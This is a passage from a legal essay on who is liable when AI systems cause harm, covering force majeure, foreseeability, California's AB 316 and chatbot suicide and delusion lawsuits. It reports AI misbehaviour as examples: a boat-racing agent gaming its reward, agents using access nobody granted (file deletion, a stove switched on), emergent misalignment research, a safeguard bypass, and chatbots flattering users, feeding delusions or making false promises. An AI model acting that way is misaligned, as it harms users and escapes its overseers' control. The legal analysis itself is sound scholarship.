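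Banks are the standard example. In 2012 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice adopted Súmula 479, a formal statement of its settled case law, which makes banks strictly liable for fraud and crimes by third parties in banking operations. If a criminal uses forged papers to open an account in someone else's name, the bank cannot escape liability by blaming the criminal, because fraud is part of the risk of running a bank. The same court has generally treated an armed robbery on a bus as an external event, because protecting passengers from gunmen is not part of running a bus service.

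European air-passenger law makes a similar distinction. In June 2005 Alitalia cancelled Friederike Wallentin-Hermann's flight from Vienna shortly before departure, having found a complex turbine defect the day before. She asked for €250 in compensation. EU rules excuse an airline from paying only for "extraordinary circumstances" that it could not have avoided by taking all reasonable measures.

In C-549/07, decided in December 2008, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that technical problems are an ordinary part of operating aircraft. They therefore excuse an airline only if they come from events "not inherent in the normal exercise of the activity of the air carrier" and beyond its actual control. Meeting the minimum maintenance rules was not enough. In *van der Lans v KLM* (2015), the court applied the same test to parts that had failed without warning before the end of their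 expected life, and it did not excuse the airline, because dealing with unexpected failures is a normal part of an airline's work.

The "extraordinary circumstances" test comes from a law meant to protect passengers and does not define force majeure, but it does cover claims that a complicated machine failed unexpectedly. By its logic, an AI developer could not use its own model's strange behavior as an excuse, because occasional strange behavior is an ordinary part of the business. The Brazilian bank cases suggest that the developer might not be excused even if a stranger had manipulated the model, at least where the product was meant to read messages from strangers.

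A business that only uses someone else's model has a better argument. In *Wallentin-Hermann*, the court gave an example of an extraordinary circumstance: a manufacturer or public authority reveals a hidden manufacturing defect that affects the safety of aircraft already in service. In 2024 it applied this idea in a case against Finnair. The fuel gauge on a new type of aircraft had failed in a way nobody had seen before, and the manufacturer later traced the failure to a hidden design defect in every aircraft of that type. The court accepted that such a failure can be extraordinary for the airline.

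If courts reasoned the same way about AI, they might excuse the Lyon accountants for a defect hidden in every copy of a model, provided the accountants had also taken reasonable measures. The developer would be in the manufacturer's position, and nothing in the Finnair case excuses the manufacturer.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. Its software, which runs deep inside Windows, tried to read a 21st piece of data where there were only 20, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. The outage tested whether a software failure at one company counts as an outside event for another, though it was caused by an ordinary bug and so is not direct evidence about emergent behavior.

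The US Department of Transportation classified the resulting airline delays as "controllable", although no airline had written the update or known that it was faulty. Airlines have committed to provide things like meals and hotel rooms for delays in this category. The classification treated a supplier's software as part of the airline's own business, but it concerned duties to passengers and was not a finding that any airline had been careless.

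Delta Air Lines took much longer to recover than its main rivals, cancelling about 7,000 flights over five days. It estimated its losses at more than $500 million and sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October. CrowdStrike's lawyers had already replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. In public, they relied on the cap and on Delta's slow recovery, and did not present the update as an event beyond CrowdStrike's control.

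In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed most of Delta's case against CrowdStrike to proceed, including claims for gross negligence and computer trespass and a narrowed fraud claim. She cited Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. The gross negligence claim matters to Delta because proving gross negligence is a common way around a liability cap. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or decide how much Delta could recover.

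### The European Parliament's 2020 proposal

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a regulation on civil liability for AI, and attached a draft that distinguished outside events from a machine's own behavior. Article 4 would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable for harm their systems caused. Operators could not have avoided liability by arguing that they had acted with due diligence, or that the harm came from an "autonomous activity, device or process driven by their AI-system". They would not have been liable, however, if force majeure had caused the harm.

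Article 8 dealt with other AI systems, where liability would have depended on fault. Operators could have defended themselves by proving due diligence. Here too, the draft kept force majeure as an excuse but did not let operators blame the system's autonomy. It did not define force majeure, so courts would still have had to decide which events were external, though they could not have included the AI's own decisions.

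The draft never became law. The Parliament cannot normally introduce EU legislation, and in 2022 the Commission instead proposed a more modest directive that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw this proposal. Džipković attributes the withdrawal to a lack of consensus among member states and stakeholders on the crucial provisions. National law still mostly governs contract liability for AI.

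### A government order

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order arrived at 5:21 pm and that, to comply, the company had to disable both models for everyone. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that access would begin returning on 1 July.

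A government action that interrupts an AI service is much closer to ordinary force majeure than a model deleting files is. Terms.Law, a commentary by the California lawyer Sergei Tokmakov, calls this "legal interruption" and warns that many software contracts handle it badly because they list earthquakes and wars but not regulators. OpenAI's May 2025 force majeure clause does list governmental action. Anthropic hardly needs its force majeure clause here, because a separate term lets it suspend a service when the law prohibits providing it, with no liability for the customer's losses.

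Even this event was only partly external. The government's reaction came from outside Anthropic, but the company understood that the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later explained that Amazon researchers had found one (MLex, 2026). It thought the finding minor and the order unjustified. But it had also said that probably no provider can make a model perfectly resistant to such methods, so they seem like an ordinary risk of selling models.

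American customers could also object that the order did not prohibit serving them. Terms.Law answers that Anthropic had no reliable way to check the nationality of the person behind an account in real time. That answer is good if no practical system could have been ready, but it would be weaker if a similar order came months later, when the company had had time to build one.

A business that built a product on Fable 5 would have had more trouble claiming force majeure against its own customers. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. If the business promised to summarize documents, it could probably have switched to one of them, so the order did not prevent it from performing. If it promised Fable 5 by name, the order made that promise impossible to keep for nearly three weeks. Under Article 1218, this would normally suspend the obligation rather than end it. Anyone who has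 signed such a contract since June 2026 will also find it hard to argue that a government shutdown was unforeseeable.

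## Unforeseeability and the claim that the AI acted on its own

In common-law countries, a stranger hurt by an AI agent will usually sue its developer for negligence, and force majeure is not a defence to that claim. The developer's obvious defence is that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. More boldly, the developer could argue that the agent acted on its own, so the agent's decision caused the harm rather than any carelessness by the developer.

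### Where foreseeability enters a negligence claim

As Abungu explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), American courts consider foreseeability at three points in a negligence claim: duty, breach and proximate cause.

The duty question is whether the defendant had to take care to protect this claimant. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally knocked down a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because it could not have foreseen harm to someone standing where she was. The dissenting judge thought that everyone owes a general duty of care and that courts should consider foreseeability under proximate cause instead.

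American states still disagree about whether foreseeability should help determine if a defendant owed a duty of care. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed it from that question. Most states keep it, and some, such as New York, examine the facts of each case closely before recognizing a duty. Judges decide whether a duty exists, so a developer who wins on that question can end the case before a jury hears any evidence.

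Juries usually decide breach, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, describes a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed for deciding it. A defendant who skips a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. The outcome does not affect the answer, so two friends who drive home equally drunk are equally careless, even if one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers.

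Proximate cause keeps a careless person from having to pay for every remote consequence. Courts ask whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A claimant can lose on this test if the type of injury, the victim or the chain of events was too unexpected.

### Whether an AI's own act can break the chain

A superseding cause is a later event so unforeseeable that the law stops holding the earlier careless person responsible. In *Watson v. Kentucky*, one of Kowert's examples, a railway carelessly spilled gasoline into a street, and the gasoline exploded. The court held that the railway would not be liable if someone had lit it on purpose, but would be liable if a man had ignited it by lighting a cigar.

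Lawyers were asking whether software could be an intervening cause that relieves a company of liability long before language models existed. The American lawyer Curtis Karnow raised the problem in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996), which concerned intelligent programs interacting across networks. In *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013), he concluded that negligence and strict liability were probably "insufficient to impose liability" on companies that sell or employ autonomous robots. Foreseeability is central to tort law, and Karnow thought that the behavior of a truly autonomous machine would not be foreseeable. He defined "autonomous" strictly enough to exclude the drones of the time.

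Kowert quotes a more specific version of the idea, in which a learning system changes with experience after its developer has sold it, so its dealings with people might become unpredictable enough to count as a superseding cause. Abungu lists Kowert among the scholars who treat unpredictability as an obstacle to liability. Kowert introduces the problem that way, but he concludes that the superseding cause doctrine will not completely shield developers.

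His main reasons are that most courts no longer treat superseding cause as a separate doctrine and just ask whether the later event was foreseeable, and that most states now let juries divide fault by percentages. Before juries could do that, judges had to make a slightly careless defendant pay for everything or nothing, and superseding cause gave them a way to excuse it. They seldom need that now. The change may not help developers much, because in states that have kept joint and several liability, a defendant with one percent of the fault can owe the whole award and must then try to recover the rest from the others at fault.

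There is also an older limit on the doctrine, which seems to me the strongest answer to the claim that the AI acted alone.

A defendant cannot rely on an intervening event as a defense if the risk of that event is what made its conduct careless. Judge Richard Posner's example, which Kowert quotes, is a zoo that lets a tiger escape and then blames the tiger. Similarly, a developer accused of releasing an agent likely to do things nobody had asked for cannot excuse itself by pointing out that the agent did one of them.

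In each of the five examples that open Kowert's article, a person behaves badly: a driver plays chicken with a self-driving car, a man knocks a delivery drone out of the sky with a baseball, a racist owner trains a robot butler. Those people are separate from the developer, so their conduct might count as a superseding cause. When an agent misbehaves without any interference, there is no such third party to blame.

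Herbosch also expects the doctrine to matter little for AI, because carelessly enabling someone else's carelessness can itself be a tort. He adds that a generous version of the doctrine would encourage developers to design systems that make their customers look negligent rather than systems that reduce harm.

### One fire at three levels of description

That leaves ordinary foreseeability, where the result can depend on how broadly a court describes the accident. Abungu imagines an agent that controls the devices in a home and turns on the electric stove while the resident is asleep. The stove ignites something nearby, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation.

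Suppose the resident had told the agent to keep the house at 19 degrees. The boiler failed at three in the morning. The agent looked for another source of heat, found it could control the stove, and switched on a burner next to a tea towel.

The claimant's lawyer will describe the accident in general terms, as an injury caused by an agent that controlled household equipment. Described that way, the accident was plainly foreseeable, since anyone who connects software to a stove knows that a mistake could burn somebody.

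A narrower description is that an agent used an appliance nobody had asked it to use and started a fire. Whether that was foreseeable depends on what developers knew at the time. In 2019 a developer might have called it far-fetched. After the PocketOS deletion and others like it, developers know that agents use whatever access they find to finish a task, and that access can include a stove.

The developer's lawyer will describe the exact sequence of events: the boiler failed, the agent had an instruction about temperature, it used a stove as a heater, and a towel was in the wrong place. Nobody foresaw that sequence, and probably nobody could have.

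Hand's formula helps show which description a court should use. Suppose an agent could start a fire in a given home through any of 1,000 different chains of events, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of happening in a year. The overall chance is one in 10,000. If a fire does $5 million of harm, the expected loss is $500 per home per year. A rule that stops the agent from turning on anything that gets hot while the household is asleep would be worth having even if it cost $100 per home. But the chain that actually happened accounts for only 50 cents of the expected loss, so preventing that chain alone would not justify spending $100.

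Kowert describes two approaches to proximate cause that would lead to different results in this case. Under the "refocused-breach" approach, the harm that occurred must be enough by itself to make the defendant careless, so the claim would fail because of the 50 cents. Under the "array-of-risks" approach, the harm only has to be one of the risks that made the conduct careless, so the claimant would win. Kowert reports that modern courts tend to prefer the array-of-risks approach.

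In the New York case *Derdiarian v. Felix*, a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site. The car hit a worker, and boiling liquid from a container set him on fire. He sued the contractor for failing to secure the site. The court held that a jury should decide whether the accident was foreseeable, because a defendant does not have to anticipate exactly how an accident will happen.

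A sensible approach would be to describe the accident in terms that cover all the accidents the missing precaution would have prevented, and only those. The rule about hot appliances would have prevented all 1,000 chains, so the description should cover the whole group. If the only useful precaution had been a warning about tea towels and failed boilers, the developer's narrow description would be fair.

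### Abungu's argument from developers' choices

Abungu argues that courts should use broad categories when an autonomous agent injures someone, and bases this on how developers build these agents. The argument starts from abstraction, the engineer's practice of defining a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. For example, the designer of a coffee machine thinks about the water and beans that go in and the coffee that comes out, but not about where the beans come from.

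According to Abungu, opacity and unpredictability come from developers' choices and are not inherent in AI. Developers choose transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, because they perform well, even though billions of interacting parameters make them very hard to interpret. Developers could have used simpler and more transparent methods, such as decision trees. When they use reinforcement learning, they also give up the ability to specify what the model will do in every situation.

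It would be unfair to let a company that makes its product unpredictable for the sake of performance use that unpredictability against the people it injures. American courts have reasoned similarly about evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and no one saw how it happened. California's Supreme Court made the hotel prove that its failure to provide a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would also have been a witness.

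Abungu then limits the proposal to personal injury, which tort law has long taken more seriously than financial loss, and to agents that can carry out several steps without supervision. Under this proposal, judges in states that examine foreseeability closely at the duty stage should accept as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the "misuse, misalignment, or malfunction" of such an agent. In states that already presume a duty, policy arguments should defeat it only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security.

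In one of Abungu's examples, a hospital agent wrongly lowers the priority of a heart patient, who dies waiting for surgery. At present, the developer might win before trial in some states by arguing that nobody could have predicted that particular scheduling error. Under the proposal, the case would go to a jury, and the developer could still argue that it had taken reasonable care.

The claim about choice is only partly convincing. Nobody could build a coding agent or a hospital scheduler of this kind out of decision trees, so developers often had to choose between an opaque agent and no agent. Abungu anticipates the objection that companies spend heavily on interpretability research, and replies that they treat it as secondary to performance. That may be true, but it does not show that a transparent alternative was available.

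Choosing an unpredictable design is also different from foreseeing a particular harm. The choice supports making developers bear the risk whether or not they foresaw it, which is an argument for strict liability. Abungu accepts that many of the reasons for strict liability apply here too. Within negligence, the choice better supports an argument about breach, because a developer that knows it cannot predict its agent has a reason to be careful about what it connects the agent to.

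Abungu would not change the proximate cause stage, so a further gap remains there. Claimants can lose at that stage if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. Abungu notes this but does not think it weighs against them, though it easily could. A developer that lost the duty argument before the judge would repeat it to the jury, and *Derdiarian* allows, but does not require, a jury to find such an accident foreseeable.

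### Whether broad categories make everything foreseeable

Herbosch reaches a similar result without proposing to change the law of foreseeability, because he thinks negligence already requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable. He also looks at the business's decision to rely on an AI agent, which comes before the accident. The business knows then that the agent will sometimes be wrong, so the question is whether taking that risk was reasonable. The business does not need a perfect agent, just as a doctor does not have to save every patient, but neither can defend a careless decision by saying that the exact outcome was a surprise.

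Abungu reports that Gabriel Weil wants courts to take a broad view of proximate cause and hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk. Weil is less confident than Herbosch that courts will do this unprompted. Some failures are fairly predictable, but he thinks judges could disagree about complex alignment failures and misuse by malicious people.

One objection to all three is that a broad enough category makes everything foreseeable. "Misuse, misalignment, or malfunction" covers almost every way an agent could hurt someone. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating have argued more generally that requiring people to prevent injuries they cannot foresee is unreasonable and will not make them more careful. Abungu replies that the proposal only moves foreseeability to the later stages, and that a duty might still encourage general precautions, such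 as more transparent models.

That reply works for duty. Drivers owe other road users a duty of care, and judges recognize that duty without asking whether the particular collision was foreseeable. The objection is stronger at the breach stage. A developer who is told only that agents sometimes injure people doesn't learn what to do differently, so a claimant should have to identify a precaution and the kind of accident it would have prevented.

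Herbosch's confidence also depends on what AI systems could do when he was writing. He describes them as "weak" AI that performs specific tasks and whose harms are obvious, such as a diagnostic tool misreading a scan or a self-driving car hitting something. He accepts that even the category of harm could be unpredictable with more general systems, and that the distinction between weak and general systems will blur as agents take on more kinds of work. It has already blurred a good deal. An agent that can write code, send email and spend money can cause most of the harms that a person with a computer can. Those harms are familiar, so they are still foreseeable in a broad sense, but the list is too long to be much of a guide.

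### What researchers can and cannot predict

How much a developer could have foreseen is partly an empirical question, and many kinds of failure are already on record. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published a catalogue of 44 agent incidents in 2026. A catalogue can put developers on notice that a kind of failure occurs, but it cannot show how often without a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

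The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, describes an older example, a system that Dario Amodei was training to play a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle in a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than winning the race. The committee's staff used the example to show that AI can behave in unexpected ways. But the example also makes it harder to call the general problem unforeseeable, where a system earns its reward by doing something its developer did not want.

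Researchers have made some progress in predicting how often a known failure will occur. A developer might test a model on a few thousand questions and see nothing wrong, then release it to people who ask billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues tried to use small tests to predict failures at that larger scale. For each test question, they estimated the probability, however small, that the model would produce a specified harmful answer. They then measured how quickly the riskiest questions became rarer as this probability rose, and extended that trend to estimate how risky the worst question would be in a much larger set.

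Their forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, and covered behaviors such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. For a court applying Hand's formula, this is evidence that a developer can sometimes estimate P before release. But the researchers had to specify the behavior first, so the method would not have revealed a type of failure that nobody had thought of. It also assumes that real users will ask the same sorts of questions as the testers.

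*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, reports one such failure. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The training data contained nothing about ethics or politics. Afterwards, on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did so on the same questions.

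The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. That model did not show the effect, so insecure code alone could not explain it. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers found the actual results very surprising.

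A company that had done similar training in 2024 would have had good evidence that experts did not expect this result, but a company that did it now would not. Even in 2024, the claim that the failure was unforeseeable would have depended on how specifically the failure was described. Hardly anyone knew that training on flawed code could make a model hostile, but it was well known that a chatbot could give dangerous advice. Checking the finished model's answers might have caught the problem whatever its cause.

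### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. The section applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant, and bars them from asserting as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In a case like PocketOS's, it could apply to the model's developer, the company that built the agent and the business that used it.

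Supporters of the bill relied heavily on *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small Canadian case. In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada then refused the discount because its policy required him to apply before flying. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him $812.02, including fees.

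In the passage of the decision that the Assembly committee quotes, the tribunal wrote that Air Canada had said it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, and had not explained why. "In effect", the tribunal said, this suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The case is famous because Air Canada supposedly made that argument itself, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reproduces a BBC article that attributes the words to the airline, but they were the tribunal's description of what the airline's position implied. The tribunal rejected the argument because a chatbot is part of the airline's website, and the airline is responsible for the information on its website.

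No one in the legislature seems to have thought the defence was a serious threat yet. The Senate committee's staff knew of no defendant who had used it successfully, and the Assembly committee's staff doubted that anyone had tried it in California. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from one of the bill's sponsors, compared the bill to the rule that the negligent owner of a dangerous dog cannot blame the dog. It argued that settling the point early would save years of motions and appeals.

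The industry group TechNet objected that the bill would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so risked creating strict liability. The Assembly committee's staff answered that the bill did not change the basis for liability. But they also quoted the Assembly Judiciary Committee's view that defendants might argue that an AI had "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose", which gave TechNet's worry some support. In the Senate, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce repeated that courts might read the bill as excluding evidence about foreseeability.

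The version that both committees analyzed contained only the ban. The enacted law adds that defendants may still present evidence "relevant to causation or foreseeability" and evidence of any other person's or entity's fault. The Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that Senate amendments had removed the opposition, and this addition addresses the opponents' main complaint in almost the same words they used.

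It also leaves a large gap. Suppose the stove fire happens in San Diego. The developer's lawyer cannot argue that the developer is not responsible because the agent decided on its own to use the stove. But she can call an engineer to testify that no test had ever shown an agent using a stove as a heater, and then argue that no reasonable developer would have expected it. Jurors might not notice much difference between the two arguments.

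The law probably prevents a developer from calling the agent's own decision a superseding cause, since that amounts to claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Kowert's analysis suggests that this argument was already weak. A developer can still make the stronger argument that the harm was unforeseeable, and the law does not specify how broadly courts should describe the harm when they decide whether it was foreseeable.

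### "Unforeseeable use" in *Raine v. OpenAI*

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him over months of conversation. In its answer that November, OpenAI said that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It said that he had broken its terms, which required parental permission for users under 18 and prohibited getting around safety measures. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

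OpenAI was referring to what the user did, not claiming that the model had surprised its developer. Its argument is closer to Kowert's driver playing chicken than to an agent that turns on a stove, and AB 316 expressly allows arguments about another person's fault. Defendants tend to list every defence they might want in an answer, because they can lose the ones they leave out, so the phrase may never become a large part of OpenAI's case.

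The argument looks weak on foreseeability. Under Kowert's approach, the question is whether a developer could expect some distressed teenagers to discuss suicide with a chatbot and get past its safeguards. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A jury could find the use foreseeable and still decide for OpenAI if it thought that the safeguards were reasonable or that better ones would not have prevented Adam's death.

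## Product defect and negligent design

The Raines accuse OpenAI of both carelessness and selling a defective product. The defect claim concerns what the developer put on the market rather than what it foresaw. A claimant may be able to win on that basis without proving that anyone was careless, but a court must first agree that a chatbot is a product.

### Product, service or speech

Strict product liability developed around physical goods. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a case about a power tool, California's Supreme Court said the purpose of strict liability was to make manufacturers bear the cost of injuries from defective products, because the injured are "powerless to protect themselves" (quoted in SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*). People who sell services, such as doctors and accountants, normally owe damages only if they were negligent. Courts have typically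 treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

A developer can also argue that a chatbot's output is speech. The First Amendment protects speech from many private lawsuits as well as from the government, so this argument could defeat both negligence and product claims.

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered all these arguments in *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies*, decided on 21 May 2025. Sewell Setzer was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. He became attached to a chatbot modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he died by suicide moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

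The company compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the Supreme Court has held are protected speech. Conway thought the comparison incomplete because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI decide which posts are hateful. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech.

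Conway's reasoning creates a problem for a developer that also wants to argue that its model's output surprised it. Arguing that nobody chose the model's words makes it harder to call them anyone's expression. The two positions could still be compatible, because Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, and a court might one day decide that this right doesn't depend on a human author.

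For product liability, the judge treated the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of an age check, the lack of any way to report a problem or exclude indecent content, and characters programmed with human mannerisms.

An age check clearly falls on the app side of that line. A trained tendency, such as agreeing with the user, is harder to place because it results from how the developer trained the model but reaches the user only as words. Conway did not have to decide where such a tendency belongs. But she counted the chatbot's mannerisms as design, and mannerisms such as "Uhm" are also words, which gives claimants some basis for arguing that a trained tendency is design too.

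Conway also allowed the negligence claim to proceed, because Garcia had adequately alleged that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk. Garcia alleged, among other things, that Google had refused in 2021 to release an earlier chatbot by the same founders, citing its safety and fairness policies.

All of this assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that Google had had no chance to show what it or Character.AI had fixed since 2021, and that such evidence could change the result. Character.AI agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so the case will not show whether it would have. The law firm McGuireWoods considers the wider legal questions largely unresolved.

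Later American rulings have let cases proceed without answering those questions. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (California Superior Court, 2026), but that title doesn't establish that ChatGPT is a product. In April a federal judge let a suit over another ChatGPT user's death continue alongside a state case, in a ruling about when federal courts should defer to state ones (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In July a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google for defamation over false statements by its Bard chatbot (Claims Journal, 2026). Starbuck doesn't need to show that Bard is a product, because defamation law has always dealt with words.

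OpenAI and Google dispute that product liability applies to their chatbots. OpenAI faces three federal suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and it has argued that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google, sued by a father over his son's suicide, argued in May that chatbots' changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product.

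### The Hangzhou ruling

In June 2025 a Mr Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's own admissions information, it acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He then sued there for 9,999 yuan.

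He lost. The court held that the promise of compensation was not binding, because an AI cannot make a legal commitment and the company had not used the chatbot to make one. Neither side appealed, and the court announced on 29 December 2025 that its judgment had taken effect, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026).

A Chinese court decided that generative AI is a service and that its provider is liable only for fault. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) ("China's first tort suit over a generative AI 'hallucination'") gives four reasons for the decision. A general chatbot has no specific purpose to check its quality against. Information is not usually highly dangerous in itself. The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the model will generate. Finally, strict liability might hold back the industry.

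The third reason reverses the rule for a tiger's keeper by treating unpredictability as grounds for leniency rather than strictness. This is partly because an imaginary campus is less dangerous than a loose tiger. But under this reasoning a provider benefits from having little control over its product, and a court that applied it to dangerous outputs would be accepting much of the natural-hazard framing.

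The court did require providers to strictly screen out illegal and harmful content, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use industry-standard accuracy measures. This provider had posted warnings and used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Liang also failed to prove any loss. CTILS adds that the court expects more from services offering healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship, so a Chinese case with facts like Garcia's could turn out differently. The ruling is also a single trial court's decision about a harmless mistake.

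### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

Where a court does accept that an AI system is a product, the claimant must show a defect. American law recognizes three types.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, such as a soda bottle with a crack that the other bottles don't have. The seller is liable for this kind of defect even if it took every possible care. A product has a design defect when the design is flawed, such as one that makes every bottle too thin. A product has a warning defect when it comes without adequate instructions or warnings about a risk, such as that the bottle may burst if frozen.

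An unexpected output could count as either of the first two. A claimant might call it a manufacturing defect by pointing to the developer's published aims. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, sets out how its models should behave. If that document is the intended design, a reply that violates it departs from the design, like the crack in the bottle, and the developer would be strictly liable for every such reply.

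The model is better described as working as trained, and I think most engineers would agree. Every copy has the same weights, and nothing went wrong in making the one this user reached. The Model Spec describes the behavior OpenAI hopes for, while the design consists of what OpenAI did to get it: the data, the rewards, the safeguards around the model and the decision to release it. On this view, the reply is evidence of a possible design defect.

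Some AI failures would still be true manufacturing defects. If a server loaded a corrupted copy of the weights, that copy would differ from the others. If an engineer accidentally trained the model on the wrong file, every copy would be affected, but the case would resemble a contaminated batch of medicine, because the developer did not follow its own plan.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, keeps true strict liability for manufacturing defects. For a design defect, it requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. It applies a similar test to inadequate warnings. Under this approach, a developer accused of a design defect faces nearly the same questions as in a negligence case, even though the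 claim is called "strict liability".

### What an ordinary user expects

Under the older test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and claimants don't have to prove that there was an alternative design. Florida's Supreme Court kept this test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and declined to add that requirement. California also allows the test, but its Supreme Court limited it in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) to cases where people can judge from everyday experience how safe the product should be. Jurors know without an engineer's help that a car shouldn't explode at a traffic light, but they may need that help to judge how its frame should crumple in a particular collision.

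Some lawsuits allege that a chatbot encouraged a user's delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. Courthouse News reports that lawyers for their estates allege ChatGPT drew him into a world of conspiracies and attempts on his life, in which he was a warrior with a divine purpose. In a separate suit, a Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

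An ordinary user would surely not expect a general-purpose assistant to tell a frightened man that people really were trying to kill him, which is a good argument for the traffic-light category. OpenAI could answer that ordinary users have little idea what a language model will do after hundreds of messages with someone who is ill, so the question is one for experts.

Advertising affects the answer, because companies help create the expectations by which a jury would judge them. A company that presents its chatbot as an expert will find it harder to argue that users should have expected nonsense. But once everyone knows that chatbots flatter people, users will expect flattery, and the test will protect them less even though the product is no safer. A general notice that answers may contain mistakes doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't warn of this particular danger, and someone in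 the middle of a delusion would struggle to act on it.

### Alternative designs for a chatbot that feeds delusions

Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, compared with what else the manufacturer could have done. California's version helps claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. That rule could matter a good deal for AI, since the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

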